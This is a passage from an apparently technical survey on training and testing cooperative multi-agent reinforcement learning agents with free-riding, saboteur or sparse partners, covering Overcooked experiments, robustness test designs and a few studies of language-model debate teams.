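Blocking some states makes a partner almost useless, as when a cook can't go near the plates. The method therefore estimates how much value the team loses when each state is blocked. It then selects states to block with probability proportional to e^(−β × lost value), where β rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, it selects a state that lowers the team's value by 2 units about 14% as often as one that doesn't lower it at all.

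The table gives average returns in four Overcooked kitchens. "Other runs" are agents trained by the same method with different random seeds. The last column shows the best of five rival methods.

| Kitchen | Self-play training, own copy | Self-play training, other runs | State blocking, own copy | State blocking, other runs | Best rival, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 246 | 168 | 107 |
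| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 333 | 316 | 175 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 257 | 256 | 227 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 193 | 160 | 140 |

When the student practised with awkward partners, its return with its own copy fell only in Forced Coordination, by 7 points, which is well within the variation between runs. The comparison with other methods may favour state blocking, because Kang and colleagues tuned their own method for each environment.

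In Counter Circuit, removing the awkward partners from training cut the cross-play return from 168 to 38, and removing the copies of the student cut it to 69. Choosing the blocked states uniformly, which made badly impaired partners more common, cut it to 119. The student therefore needed both good and limited partners, and it did better with fewer of the worst ones.

Forty people then played 60-second games with the agents. Teams with the state-blocking student scored highest in all five kitchens and had the fewest collisions per delivery. But none of the student's training partners had an incentive to stand idle or sabotage the task, so these results are evidence only for including limited partners.

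### Partners that know some of the conventions

A partner can also be limited in the conventions it can follow. *ConventionPlay* first trains partners that each know one convention, then adaptive partners that each learn to follow several conventions but not all of them. The student practises with both kinds and has to discover whether its partner can switch to a better convention.

A student that tries to lead its partner to a better convention loses points while it tries. Suppose a game lasts 20 rounds, and the partner's current convention earns 1 point per round while another earns 2. A student that follows the partner immediately scores 20. A student that tries the better convention for three rounds, scoring nothing in them, ends up with 34 if the partner then switches, or 17 if the partner never does and the student returns to the current convention. Trying gives a higher average score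 if more than 3/17 of partners, or about 18%, can switch. A student trained only with rigid partners therefore learns never to try the better convention.

The trained students did behave this way. With a partner fixed on the worst convention, they tried alternatives for three to six rounds, while most rival students gave in within three. When conventions differ in value, the paper reports gains of 10–50% with adaptive partners and losses of 0–5% with rigid ones. The biggest gain came in a manufacturing game where the partners must agree on a sequence of tools. When every sequence had a different value, the student scored 53.7 with adaptive partners, and the best rival scored 14.5.

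The loss was sometimes larger than the summary figure. In a version of the same game where only some sequences differed in value, the student scored 74.3 with rigid partners, while the best rival scored 81.3. Losing seven points is still acceptable if many partners can adapt, but not if hardly any can.

### Free-riders

A free-rider leaves the work to others because working carries a penalty that only the worker bears. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two players each receive 1 point if at least one of them works, and any player who works loses 0.4 points. If its partner never works, the student earns 0.6 points by working and 0 by not working, so its best response is to work.

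If an idle partner is frozen, training will teach the student to do the work itself. But a partner that can learn then has an incentive to stay idle, since it earns 1 instead of 0.6. The student may therefore need to practise with free-riders that respond to what it does.

*Learning to Contest* studied this in teams of six. At each of 100 steps, an agent can claim a resource or yield. A sole claimant gets all of it. If several agents claim it, a fraction c is wasted and they split the rest. If nobody claims it, it goes to the agent that has received least. When one free-rider claims and a poor agent contests the claim, each receives (1 − c)/2. At c = 0.5, each gets 0.25, whereas without the contest the free-rider would get 1 and the poor agent nothing.

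The study compared students trained with a defector that always claims to students trained with a growing collection of defectors that had learned to exploit them. Each training episode had zero, one or two defectors. The table shows the free-riding ratio, which is the defector's share divided by a fair share. A ratio of 1 is fair, and 6 means a single defector takes everything.

| Waste c | Trained with static defectors, tested with a learned one | Trained with learned defectors, tested with a learned one | Trained with learned defectors, tested with one that always claims |
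|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 | 1.72 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 | 3.93 |

Learned defectors were the better training partners, though the test also used a learned defector, so familiarity may explain some of the difference. The last column shows that the protection works largely by deterrence. The learned defector claimed almost nothing for three quarters of the episode, then took what it could near the end, when little time remained for a response. A defector that ignores punishment can't be deterred this way, and at c = 0.9 such a defector took about two thirds of the resource.

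These students did not become generally distrustful. With no defector present, they wasted at most 3% of the resource. But similar training made agents using FEN, an older method that rewards agents for a high team average and for staying close to it, claim at every step when c = 0.5. They did this even among themselves, and wasted half of the resource. The paper attributes this to FEN's reward, although the FEN agents also had different neural networks from the students. Training with defectors can therefore make agents distrustful, but does not always do so.

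### Exaggerating a partner's failures

Qu and colleagues don't add a fixed set of bad partners. They train each agent with an adversary that tries to lower its return while staying close to its partner's current behaviour. In a game with a single decision, the agent's value for an action is

lowest value over p of: average return under p + (1/τ) · KL(p, q).

Here q is the partner's actual policy and p is the adversary's. KL measures how far p is from q, and a larger τ lets the adversary move further away. KL is infinite if p gives any probability to an action the partner never takes, so the adversary can only exaggerate faults that the partner already shows occasionally.

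Suppose the partner in the working game works 90% of the time. Relying on the partner earns 0.9 on average, while working always earns 0.6. The formula reduces the value of relying on the partner to 0.45 at τ = 5, so the agent works. The agent switches from relying on the partner to working at about τ = 3.4.

In a version of Overcooked with costs for moving and colliding, ordinary training produced a free-rider in all 30 runs. With the limited adversary, both cooks contributed and earned higher returns with both training partners and new partners. In a game where two agents chase a third, the method slightly lowered returns in training but improved them with new partners. Qu and colleagues argue that unrestricted adversaries often make agents too cautious, which is another form of the distrust objection.

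### Training language models with poor teammates

The same method is one of the few tested in training language models. Qu and colleagues trained four small Qwen models to debate school mathematics problems, then paired models of different sizes. Training with the adversary raised the share of problems that both models answered correctly by 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points compared with ordinary multi-agent training. The largest gain was from 71.0% to 84.8%.

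With an untrained Llama model as the partner, the Qwen models' own accuracy rose by 1.7 to 8.5 points. Debates that began with one right and one wrong answer also ended more often with both models right, which simple stubbornness would not have produced. But the error bars cover only repeated tests of the trained models, not repeated training, so the gains could vary more than the error bars show.

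*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) examined models surrounded by supportive or misleading peers. In one difficult condition with opposing peers, reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score for resisting them from 54.0 to 57.7 and its score for making good use of interaction from 13.9 to 16.7. The model became less confident, but it didn't gain resistance by ignoring its peers. The improvements from supervised training on examples were less general.

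*Loyal Agents* (2026) trains language models for conversations where the other side's interests conflict with those of the person they represent. The other side is a language model that doesn't learn during training. It can expose leaks of information by the model being trained, but it lacks the advantage that learned defectors had in the resource game, because it can't learn to exploit that model's new habits.

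### From shared rewards to partly conflicting ones

Training with an unhelpful partner can help only if the agent has a better response to learn. In *Learning to Contest*, the defence against free-riding depended on agents gaining something by contesting a claim. Under a rule that gave a contested resource to the richest claimant, the free-riding ratio rose to about 5.5 out of 6. A poor agent gained nothing by contesting. Similarly, a cook gains nothing by trying to work with a partner that always blocks the stove.

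Training also needs good partners. The resource game included episodes with no defectors, and Kang and colleagues' students needed to train with copies of themselves as well as with limited partners. Without ordinary cooperation in training, a student has little reason to learn when it can rely on its partner.

Advice about adversaries is harder to apply here. A selfish exploiter seeks a high return for itself, so it may back down when exploitation no longer raises that return. This makes learned exploiters useful partners in games with conflicting interests, but deterrence won't work on a saboteur whose goal is a low return.

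The student may also have to change how it responds to an idle partner. Doing the partner's work makes sense if the reward is fully shared and the student can manage the work. But when each agent is penalized individually for the work it does, always doing the partner's work can encourage a partner that is still learning to stay idle, so the student also needs practice in refusing or contesting the work.

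Some benefits found with private costs also do not extend to fully shared rewards. In another example from Qu and colleagues, two robots push an object towards a target that requires a total force of 1. Each loses half the square of the shortfall plus half the square of its own force. Without risk aversion, each pushes with an average force of 0.33, leaving part of the work to the other. With moderate risk aversion, each pushes with an average of 0.4, and its average loss falls from 0.111 to 0.100, excluding a constant for random variation. With too much risk aversion, each pushes with nearly 0.5 and loses almost 0.125. If the robots shared all their costs as well as the reward, 0.4 would be each one's best choice even without risk aversion, because there would be no free-riding to correct.

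## How to test robustness to rogue and sparse partners

Researchers can test whether a training method still produces a good student when the training population contains bad partners, or whether a trained student copes when it meets one. The results can differ. In the factory experiments, agents trained with many antagonists coped well with antagonists but worked less well with ordinary teammates.

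*Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries* (2022) argued that nobody knew how to train an agent to collaborate when an adversary might secretly control one of its partners. Testing agents that are already trained is simpler. *BARD-MARL* (2026), a study of cooperating traffic signals, used only trustworthy signals in training and then compromised 10%, 20% or 30% of them for the test. Such an experiment can't show how the compromised signals would have affected training.

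### Adding rogues to the training population

A test of a training method could start with 20 competent partners that call for different responses. The tester trains one student with all 20, and others with populations in which rogues replace 1, 2, 4 or 8 of the partners. These populations range from 5% to 40% rogues. That range includes the 23% threshold from the earlier example, above which even a skilled student did best by working alone.

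Each population should contain only one kind of rogue, so that the tester can tell which kind made the student do worse. Good candidates are the constant saboteur, the handshake saboteur, and a partner like the robot chef that stops permanently when a teammate comes too close.

Replacing eight good partners with rogues also leaves the population with fewer good partners, which could do harm by itself. Each contaminated population therefore needs a control in which copies of the remaining good partners take the rogues' places. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) used a similar control with teams of seven language models. Four members were always strong and honest, and the other three were different mixtures of weak and malicious models. The experiment used only 30 mathematics problems, but the results didn't get steadily worse as malicious models replaced weak ones, which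 is a reason to test several levels of contamination instead of just the highest.

Varying the size of the population may also be useful. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (2026) did this for agents that learn from pooled experience. In one of its four environments, the corrupted share ranged from zero to 1% and the number of agents from 1,600 to 4,800. Adding agents reduced the error at every level of corruption. The result may not carry over to partners, since those agents only supply data. A tester could check whether two rogues in 40 do as much damage as one in 20.

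### Making informative partners scarce

To test robustness to sparsity, the tester cuts the number of informative partners from 20 to 10, 5, 2 and 1. The tester fills the empty places with either copies of the remaining partners or policies that act at random.

Copies reduce the variety of the population, but the student can still learn from every partner until it has mastered the originals. Random policies reduce the variety by the same amount and also waste episodes, so the difference between the two results is the effect of that waste.

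This comparison works only if the student learns nothing from the random policies, and in some kitchens it may learn from them to work alone. The tester can check this by training a student with only random policies and seeing whether it improves. The good partners need checking too, because the student stops learning from them as it masters them. The most direct method is to copy the student at intervals, train each copy briefly with one partner, and see whether its return with that partner rises.

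The tester then trains students from every population under each of the four sampling rules: uniform, lowest-return, regret and learnability.

### Telling dilution from distortion

The tester runs each condition with two training budgets. Under the first, all students play the same total number of episodes. Under the second, each student trains until it has played as many informative episodes as the student in the clean population. Informative episodes are those with partners other than the rogues and random policies, and the tester can count them easily because the tester planted those partners.

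With uniform sampling, the second budget is 1.67 times as long as the first when the population has eight rogues, and 20 times as long when it has one good partner and 19 random policies. The two budgets are the same for populations filled with copies, because an episode with a copy counts as informative. Harm counts as dilution if it disappears under the longer budget and as distortion if it remains.

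Here is how the results might look, with invented returns:

| Population | Equal total episodes | Equal informative episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 good partners | 100 | 100 |
| 12 good partners and 8 copies | 96 | 96 |
| 12 good partners and 8 constant saboteurs | 84 | 95 |
| 12 good partners and 8 handshake saboteurs | 70 | 74 |

Training with the constant saboteurs lowered the student's score by 16 points. It would have lost 4 of those anyway, because the population has eight fewer good partners. Longer training recovers another 11, so that loss is due to dilution, and the last point could be chance. The handshake saboteurs lowered the score by 30 points, of which 4 are due to the missing partners, 4 to dilution and 22 to distortion.

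The longer budget doesn't always remove all dilution. If the episodes with rogues are as noisy as the others, the student needs 2.8 times as many episodes, not 1.67 times, to make up for eight rogues. The tester should therefore keep training the student until it stops improving before calling the remaining harm distortion. Many programs also lower the learning rate during training, and the tester has to stretch that schedule to fit the longer run.

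### Held-out partners, seeds and confidence intervals

The students' final test should use competent partners that played no part in training. Tuning needs a separate set of partners. For most methods and tasks in the *JaxAHT* benchmark, the researchers tried 140 combinations of settings and kept the one that did best with validation partners, which appeared in neither training nor the final test. The settings made a large difference. In a contamination test, it makes sense to tune each sampling rule on the clean population and then keep those settings fixed, since a designer who doesn't know about the rogues can't tune for them.

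Results also vary between training runs that differ only in their random seed. If the standard deviation between runs is 15 points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two conditions is about ±22 points with 5 runs per condition, ±14 with 10, and ±10 with 20. The *JaxAHT* benchmark used five runs, which would be enough to detect a collapse but probably not the effect of one rogue in 20. Playing more test episodes with the same five students wouldn't help much.

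Each run should draw its partners from a larger pool. Otherwise the results might depend on the quirks of a few saboteurs. Within a run, the clean and contaminated populations should share a seed and as many good partners as possible. The tester can then compare them pair by pair, which usually narrows the confidence interval for the difference.

*JaxAHT* reports bootstrapped confidence intervals. To compute one, a program repeatedly draws a random sample of the results, allowing repeats, and averages each sample. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages. In a contamination test, the program should draw students at random and include all of each student's results. A badly trained student tends to do badly with everyone, so treating its results with different partners as independent would make the interval too narrow.

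The full design has 25 populations: one clean, 12 with rogues, four controls and eight sparse. With four sampling rules, and longer runs where needed, there are 164 conditions, or 1,640 runs at ten per condition. *JaxAHT* reports training 300 students on one graphics processor in 126 minutes, for 3 million steps each in a small foraging game. At that speed, and with 30 million steps for a standard run, as in the paper's benchmark, the whole design would take roughly nine days, plus the time to make the partners. A larger game could take far longer.

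### What to measure

Four measures cover the main ways in which a student can fall short:

- **Return with held-out competent partners.** This is the student's mean return over all of them. They should all act in good faith, because rogues in the final test would mix up the two questions.
- **Episodes to a threshold.** This is how long the student takes to reach, for example, 80% of the clean student's final return. Some runs may never reach it, so the tester should report how many do. Averaging only the successful runs would flatter a method that usually fails but is quick when it works.
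- **Regret against a trained best response.** This is the cooperative regret from the sampling rules, with a trained policy standing in for the exact best response.
- **Mean of the worst tenth of pairings.** Ten students and 20 test partners make 200 pairings, and this is the average of the lowest 20.

Regret corrects for weak partners, with whom nobody could earn much. *JaxAHT* makes a similar correction by dividing the student's return by the best response's. Regret and this ratio can rank results differently. If the best response earns 200 and the student earns 160, the regret is 40 and the ratio is 0.8. With a weaker partner, the best response might earn 20 and the student nothing, so the regret is only 20 but the ratio is zero. If a constant saboteur holds everyone to zero, the ratio is undefined, but the regret is zero, as it should be when the student could not have done better.

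Both corrections depend on a good estimate of the best response's return. *JaxAHT* trained a policy with each test partner for 10 million steps, tested every policy with every partner, and kept the highest return for each partner. Some students in the benchmark still exceeded these estimates, so the estimates were raised again. A contamination test should likewise use the highest return that any policy achieved with each partner, and apply the same figure to every condition.

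The average of the worst tenth of 200 results will be too low, because those results are partly due to bad luck. The tester can avoid this by using half of the episodes to find the worst pairings and the other half to measure them. Ranking pairings by regret or ratio is also better than ranking them by raw return, which may just pick out the weakest partners.

### How an average hides a failure

Suppose one student earns 80 points with each of 20 partners. Another earns 92 with each of 18 of them and nothing with the other two. The second has the higher average, 82.8, but its mean score with its worst tenth of partners is 0, compared with 80 for the first.

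Jing and colleagues' benchmark tests models with four families of hand-written partners in Overcooked V2. In one kitchen, both of the main methods averaged 12.5 points, scoring 0, 0, 10 and 40 with the four families. The 40 came from partners designed to find the most useful job and do it without help.

Even the return of 40 is weak evidence of the models' ability, because an agent that acted at random also earned 40 with those partners. The random agent averaged 12.4 over the four families. Comparing each student with a random agent in the same seat is an easy way to find out how much of the return comes from the partner.

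### Unit tests for a finished student

Programmers often test software with unit tests, each of which sets up one situation and checks for the right result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to agents that play Overcooked. They had first tried testing agents with people, but human play varied so much that they would have needed a huge number of participants.

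They looked for situations in which the right move would be obvious to a person, and played against trained agents to find more. The result was ten kinds of test in four new kitchens, each with several starting positions. Five kinds concern the state of the kitchen, such as a finished soup left on a counter. The other five concern the partner:

| Situation | What the student must do |
|---|---|
| The partner blocks the dispenser for an object the student needs | Take one from a counter |
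| Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down |
| The student is in the partner's way | Move |
| The partner stands still | Take over its jobs |
| The partner acts at random | Take over its jobs |

In principle, the student needs memory for the last two, because a single observation doesn't show that a partner has stopped playing. The researchers ran each test 50 times and recorded the share of successes. They trained five students with each method, and no method produced a score above 65%.

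For comparison, the researchers also tested a hand-written planning program and a program that imitated human players. They either tuned the planner's settings for the greatest ability or fitted them to human play.

| Player | Kitchen tests | Partner tests without memory | Partner tests with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% |
| Planner, fitted to people | 81% | 74% | 53% |
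| Imitation of people | 21% | 45% | 29% |

The fitted planner and the imitator earned similar average rewards with a separate set of 20 partners, 77.7 and 71.8. These averages barely indicated that one of them would fail four out of five kitchen tests. However, the capable planner scored 75% on the memory tests with almost no memory, so passing them doesn't prove that a student has recognised its partner.

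For some training methods, the tests and the average reward also gave different results. When Knott and colleagues started training episodes from positions in recorded human games, test scores generally rose, but the average reward stayed the same or fell. Training with 20 imitators instead of one improved both. Training with 20 planners usually made no difference or did harm, possibly because the planners varied too much for the student to learn from. All of these partners were models of human play, so the experiment did not test contamination by rogues.

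The tests also include no saboteurs. The researchers considered searching for the most harmful partner but rejected the idea because such a partner could guarantee a return of zero by standing at the serving counter. They also dropped situations with more than one reasonable answer, which keeps the scoring simple but excludes many clashes of convention, where the right move depends on what the partner expects.

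### What current suites test

None of three newer test suites deliberately adds rogues to the training population or includes a test partner built to work against the team.

*JaxAHT* has the widest range of test partners. Some are hand-written, such as an Overcooked cook that only handles onions and a forager that waits for its teammate to get into position first. Others are trained with self-play, BRDiv, L-BRDiv or CoMeDi, or come from records of human play.

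The partners from BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi could include accidental saboteurs, and the suite's quality checks might not catch them. The checks test whether a partner can earn a high return with its own best response and does worse with other partners' best responses. A handshake saboteur meets both criteria. The researchers also compared the partners' behaviour, but only in games with their own best responses, where a handshake saboteur would cooperate.

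The researchers filtered the human data more strictly. They collected 1,440 foraging games from 180 people and kept 1,299, after removing players they judged not to be acting in good faith. These were players whose moves failed more than 35% of the time, who idled more than 15% of the time, or who scored zero in at least five of eight games. This is a sensible way to build a competent partner, but it also removes confused beginners and people who stopped paying attention, whom a deployed agent may well meet.

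Jing and colleagues filtered their training data in a similar way. For each kitchen, they recorded students learning to play with 80 trained partners, then kept the histories that showed good final results and clear improvement, which made up an eighth of the recorded steps. The filter would tend to discard a history in which the student learned nothing from its partner, so the data provide little evidence about how the models would learn from a sparse population.

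The researchers' hand-written test partners range from very passive to self-sufficient. With the most passive family in one kitchen, agents trained with the two main methods scored −18.0 and −23.4, while a random agent scored 0. The partner wasn't trying to lose points, so the trained agents were presumably delivering wrong dishes or getting in its way. The researchers also compared the last 20 episodes with each partner to the first 20. This comparison would be useful in tests with rogues, because an agent that starts badly may still learn to protect itself.

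Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024), in *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, tested students in unfamiliar kitchens with unfamiliar partners. Training used no partner population, but it was contaminated in a different way, because about a quarter of the randomly generated kitchens were impossible to cook in. The students did poorly in new kitchens. The impossible kitchens may have contributed, but the researchers did not train a comparison group without them, so the size of any effect is unknown.

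Each test kitchen had its own two populations of 24 trained partners, with low, medium and high skill. The table gives average returns with the population made by Fictitious Co-Play. The fourth column shows results for the best method that trained on generated kitchens, and the last shows results for students trained in the test kitchens.

| Kitchen | Motionless agent | Random agent | Best student from generated kitchens | Student from the test kitchens |
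|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 20.7 | 66.0 | 72.2 | 120.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 5.3 | 7.4 | 45.7 | 126.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 1.0 | 20.5 | 24.0 | 59.6 |
| Counter Circuit | 0.4 | 8.9 | 11.7 | 22.6 |
| Forced Coordination | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 22.1 |

In Cramped Room, the best student trained on generated kitchens earned only 6 points more than a random agent. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also counted the episodes in which the pair served at least two soups, to separate purposeful play from luck. The random agent met this threshold in 69% of Cramped Room episodes, so its partners must have been doing much of the work. The motionless agent did far worse, probably because it stood in the way. Random and idle players are therefore not interchangeable as useless teammates.

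### Testing for sabotage and false alarms

A test of robustness to sabotage needs a task in which a good response can save part of the reward, such as a kitchen with a second serving counter. It must also check for false alarms, because a student can protect itself from rogues by refusing to work with anybody. *BARD-MARL* avoids part of this problem by giving its detectors the true share of compromised signals, which an agent working with strangers wouldn't know.

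One way to test robustness is to pair the student with each of two partners that behave identically for the first half of the episode. After that, the good partner keeps cooperating and the rogue starts undoing the student's work. Suppose the best possible return is 180 with the good partner and 60 with the rogue. A suspicious student that works alone from the start earns 90 with the good partner and 60 with the rogue, so its regrets are 90 and 0. A more trusting student earns 170 and 40, so its regrets are 10 and 20.

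The suspicious student looks perfect in a test that includes only the rogue, but it does better overall only if more than 80% of the partners it meets are rogues.
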